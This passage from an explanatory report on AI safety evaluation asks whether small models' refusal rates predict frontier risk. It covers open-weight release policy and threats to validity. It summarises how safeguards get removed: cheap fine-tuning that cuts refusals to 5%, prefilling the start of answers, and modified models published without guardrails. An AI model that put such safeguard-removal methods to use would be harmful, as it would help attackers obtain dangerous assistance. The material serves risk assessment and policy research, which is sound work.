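METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One recommendation was to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability, and OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version trained only to stop refusing. But OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for "High" capability, so outsiders could not check how it reached its conclusion from the test scores.

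In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes one test of whether a model could turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Even an open model this large would have been a poor guide to how well frontier models could carry out cyberattacks.

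### Why refusal matters less once anyone can download the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can change how often it refuses. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* cites a 2026 study by Yong and colleagues in which $500 of fine-tuning cut Kimi K2.5's refusals of HarmBench requests from 100% to 5%. An attacker may not need to retrain the model, as FAR.AI showed by supplying the start of Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers.

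Most attackers would not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can do so and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open models modified in this way.

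The original developer cannot recall these copies. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can remove them, which hinders casual users, but a motivated attacker may have saved a copy or may find one elsewhere.

The released model's refusal rate can still help assess the risk from unmodified use, such as how often an ordinary user would receive harmful advice, but it is very weak evidence of what an expert attacker could obtain.

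Removing harmful material from a model's training data may offer more lasting protection than adding defences after training. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning. Partial filtering may achieve less. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, yet the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool.

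The same reasoning would apply to a closed frontier model if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they warn that data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A developer therefore has reason to measure what its closed models could do without safeguards.

### Errors in both directions

There seems to be no documented case of an official threat assessment going wrong because it relied on a small model's refusal rate, but published experiments show that such an assessment could overstate or understate the threat.

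An assessor who used Pal's results on the small Gemma 2 model to estimate the templates' success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have overestimated it by a factor of seven.

Small-model results can lead an assessor to understate risk. In Sachdeva and colleagues' tests, the attack based on false reasoning worked well on GPT-4o but never on three small models. An assessor who used those small models to choose which attacks to test further would have discarded it.

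### Should developers have to release small companion models?

Small models might be better stand-ins if frontier developers built them for that purpose. Upadhyay and colleagues proposed in 2025 that governments require this. A company that deployed a frontier model would have one to three months to release a small "analog model". The company would train it on the same data with the same objectives, distil it from the frontier model and let anyone download the weights.

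The companion would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter companion would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. They suggest starting with a year of voluntary releases.

A companion would share the frontier model's developer, generation and training data, which would remove several differences that make current comparisons hard to interpret. But the size rule may make companions more expensive than estimated. An 8-billion-parameter companion would satisfy the rule only for frontier models with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need a companion with at least 14 billion parameters.

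Distillation also does not reliably copy a teacher's refusals, and a companion would lack the filters around the deployed system, so its refusal rate would still be a poor estimate of the frontier system's. Upadhyay and colleagues rely more on evidence that researchers can transfer safety methods between models, such as the steering-vector experiments. They acknowledge that frontier models may behave in ways that small companions do not, and that research on such transfer is still early.

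The more closely a companion model resembled the frontier model, the more it could also help attackers, because jailbreaks tend to transfer better between similar models. Upadhyay and colleagues propose a security evaluation before release and suggest that regulators could recommend output filters, but anyone who downloaded the companion could leave out the filter.

One could also argue that companions are unnecessary because much useful safety research needs no frontier model. For example, researchers needed only existing open models to discover shallow safety training and the refusal direction, and to test both findings at larger sizes.

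Any model that refuses is enough for studying how refusal can work, but finding out whether a particular frontier system is safe requires testing that system. This distinction partly resolves the disagreement over whether safety research needs the most capable models. Leaders of frontier companies have argued that it does, because some dangerous behavior appears only in those models.

### Threats to validity

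König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, explain why a well-run experiment on a cheap substitute can still give the wrong answer. They treat an experiment as an attempt to measure the effect of a change to a particular training recipe:

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the same safety-reasoning examples. The training reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B complied with but increased it for GPT-OSS-20B. Even if both measurements are correct, an assessor who used one to predict the other would have got the direction wrong.

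König and colleagues describe four requirements for a sound conclusion:

- **Statistical validity:** there is enough data for a reliable estimate.
- **Internal validity:** the change really caused the effect.
- **External validity:** the effect also occurs in the model of interest.
- **Construct validity:** the experiment changes and measures what the researchers meant to study.

Experiments on small models can have strong statistical and internal validity because researchers can train many copies and change one thing at a time. Their main weakness is external validity. Running more of them cannot show that a result holds at a larger scale, so researchers have to check it on larger models.

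Predictions from small models have sometimes been very accurate. König and colleagues describe developers who predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts work best for errors in predicting text, which fall smoothly as models grow. They often fail when the training recipe changes, and researchers cannot use small models to study a behavior that appears only in larger ones.

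Pal compared models that companies had already released. This approach avoids training large models, but it weakens internal validity because released models often differ in several ways at once.

Substituting one procedure or measure for another can also threaten construct validity, even when the experiment uses the right model. To study whether a model leaks private training data, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that data several times, because repeating its pretraining would cost too much. König and colleagues say this tends to overstate leakage, since models typically forget examples they saw only once, early in pretraining. That example is not about refusal, but the safety-gap study similarly uses a multiple-choice biology exam as a proxy for the ability to help someone build a weapon, and a model could be much better at one than the other.

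### Choosing a test for the decision

The evidence an assessor needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Researchers waste some time if results from a small model lead them to try a useless attack, but a developer that wrongly decides open weights are safe to release cannot undo the release.

Tse and colleagues recommend fully releasing a model's weights only if the risk remains acceptable after someone maliciously modifies the model. In less clear cases, they recommend restricted access or a staged release, and they would suspend the release of any model that crossed a defined danger threshold. They argue that a capability acceptable in a closed system may be too dangerous in an open one, because a developer loses control of open weights.

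Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The table applies these considerations to five common uses of small models.

| Use | Does a small model suffice? | Check to add |
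|---|---|---|
| Screening attacks | Yes for finding candidates, but not for ruling attacks out | Try the candidates on the target system, along with attacks that the small model may have been unable to follow |
| Testing a mechanism | Yes for showing how refusal can work | Repeat the experiment on larger models from several families, and ask developers to repeat it on closed ones |
| Ranking defences | Only for choosing which defences to test further | Compare them on a large, well-defended model, using adaptive attacks and harmless requests |
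| Estimating a deployed rate | No | Test the deployed system with its safeguards on, and state the attack and the number of attempts |
| Clearing a system for release | No | Measure the system's own dangerous capabilities with refusals removed. For a closed system, also test the complete safeguards. For open weights, also test modified versions and compare them with models already available |
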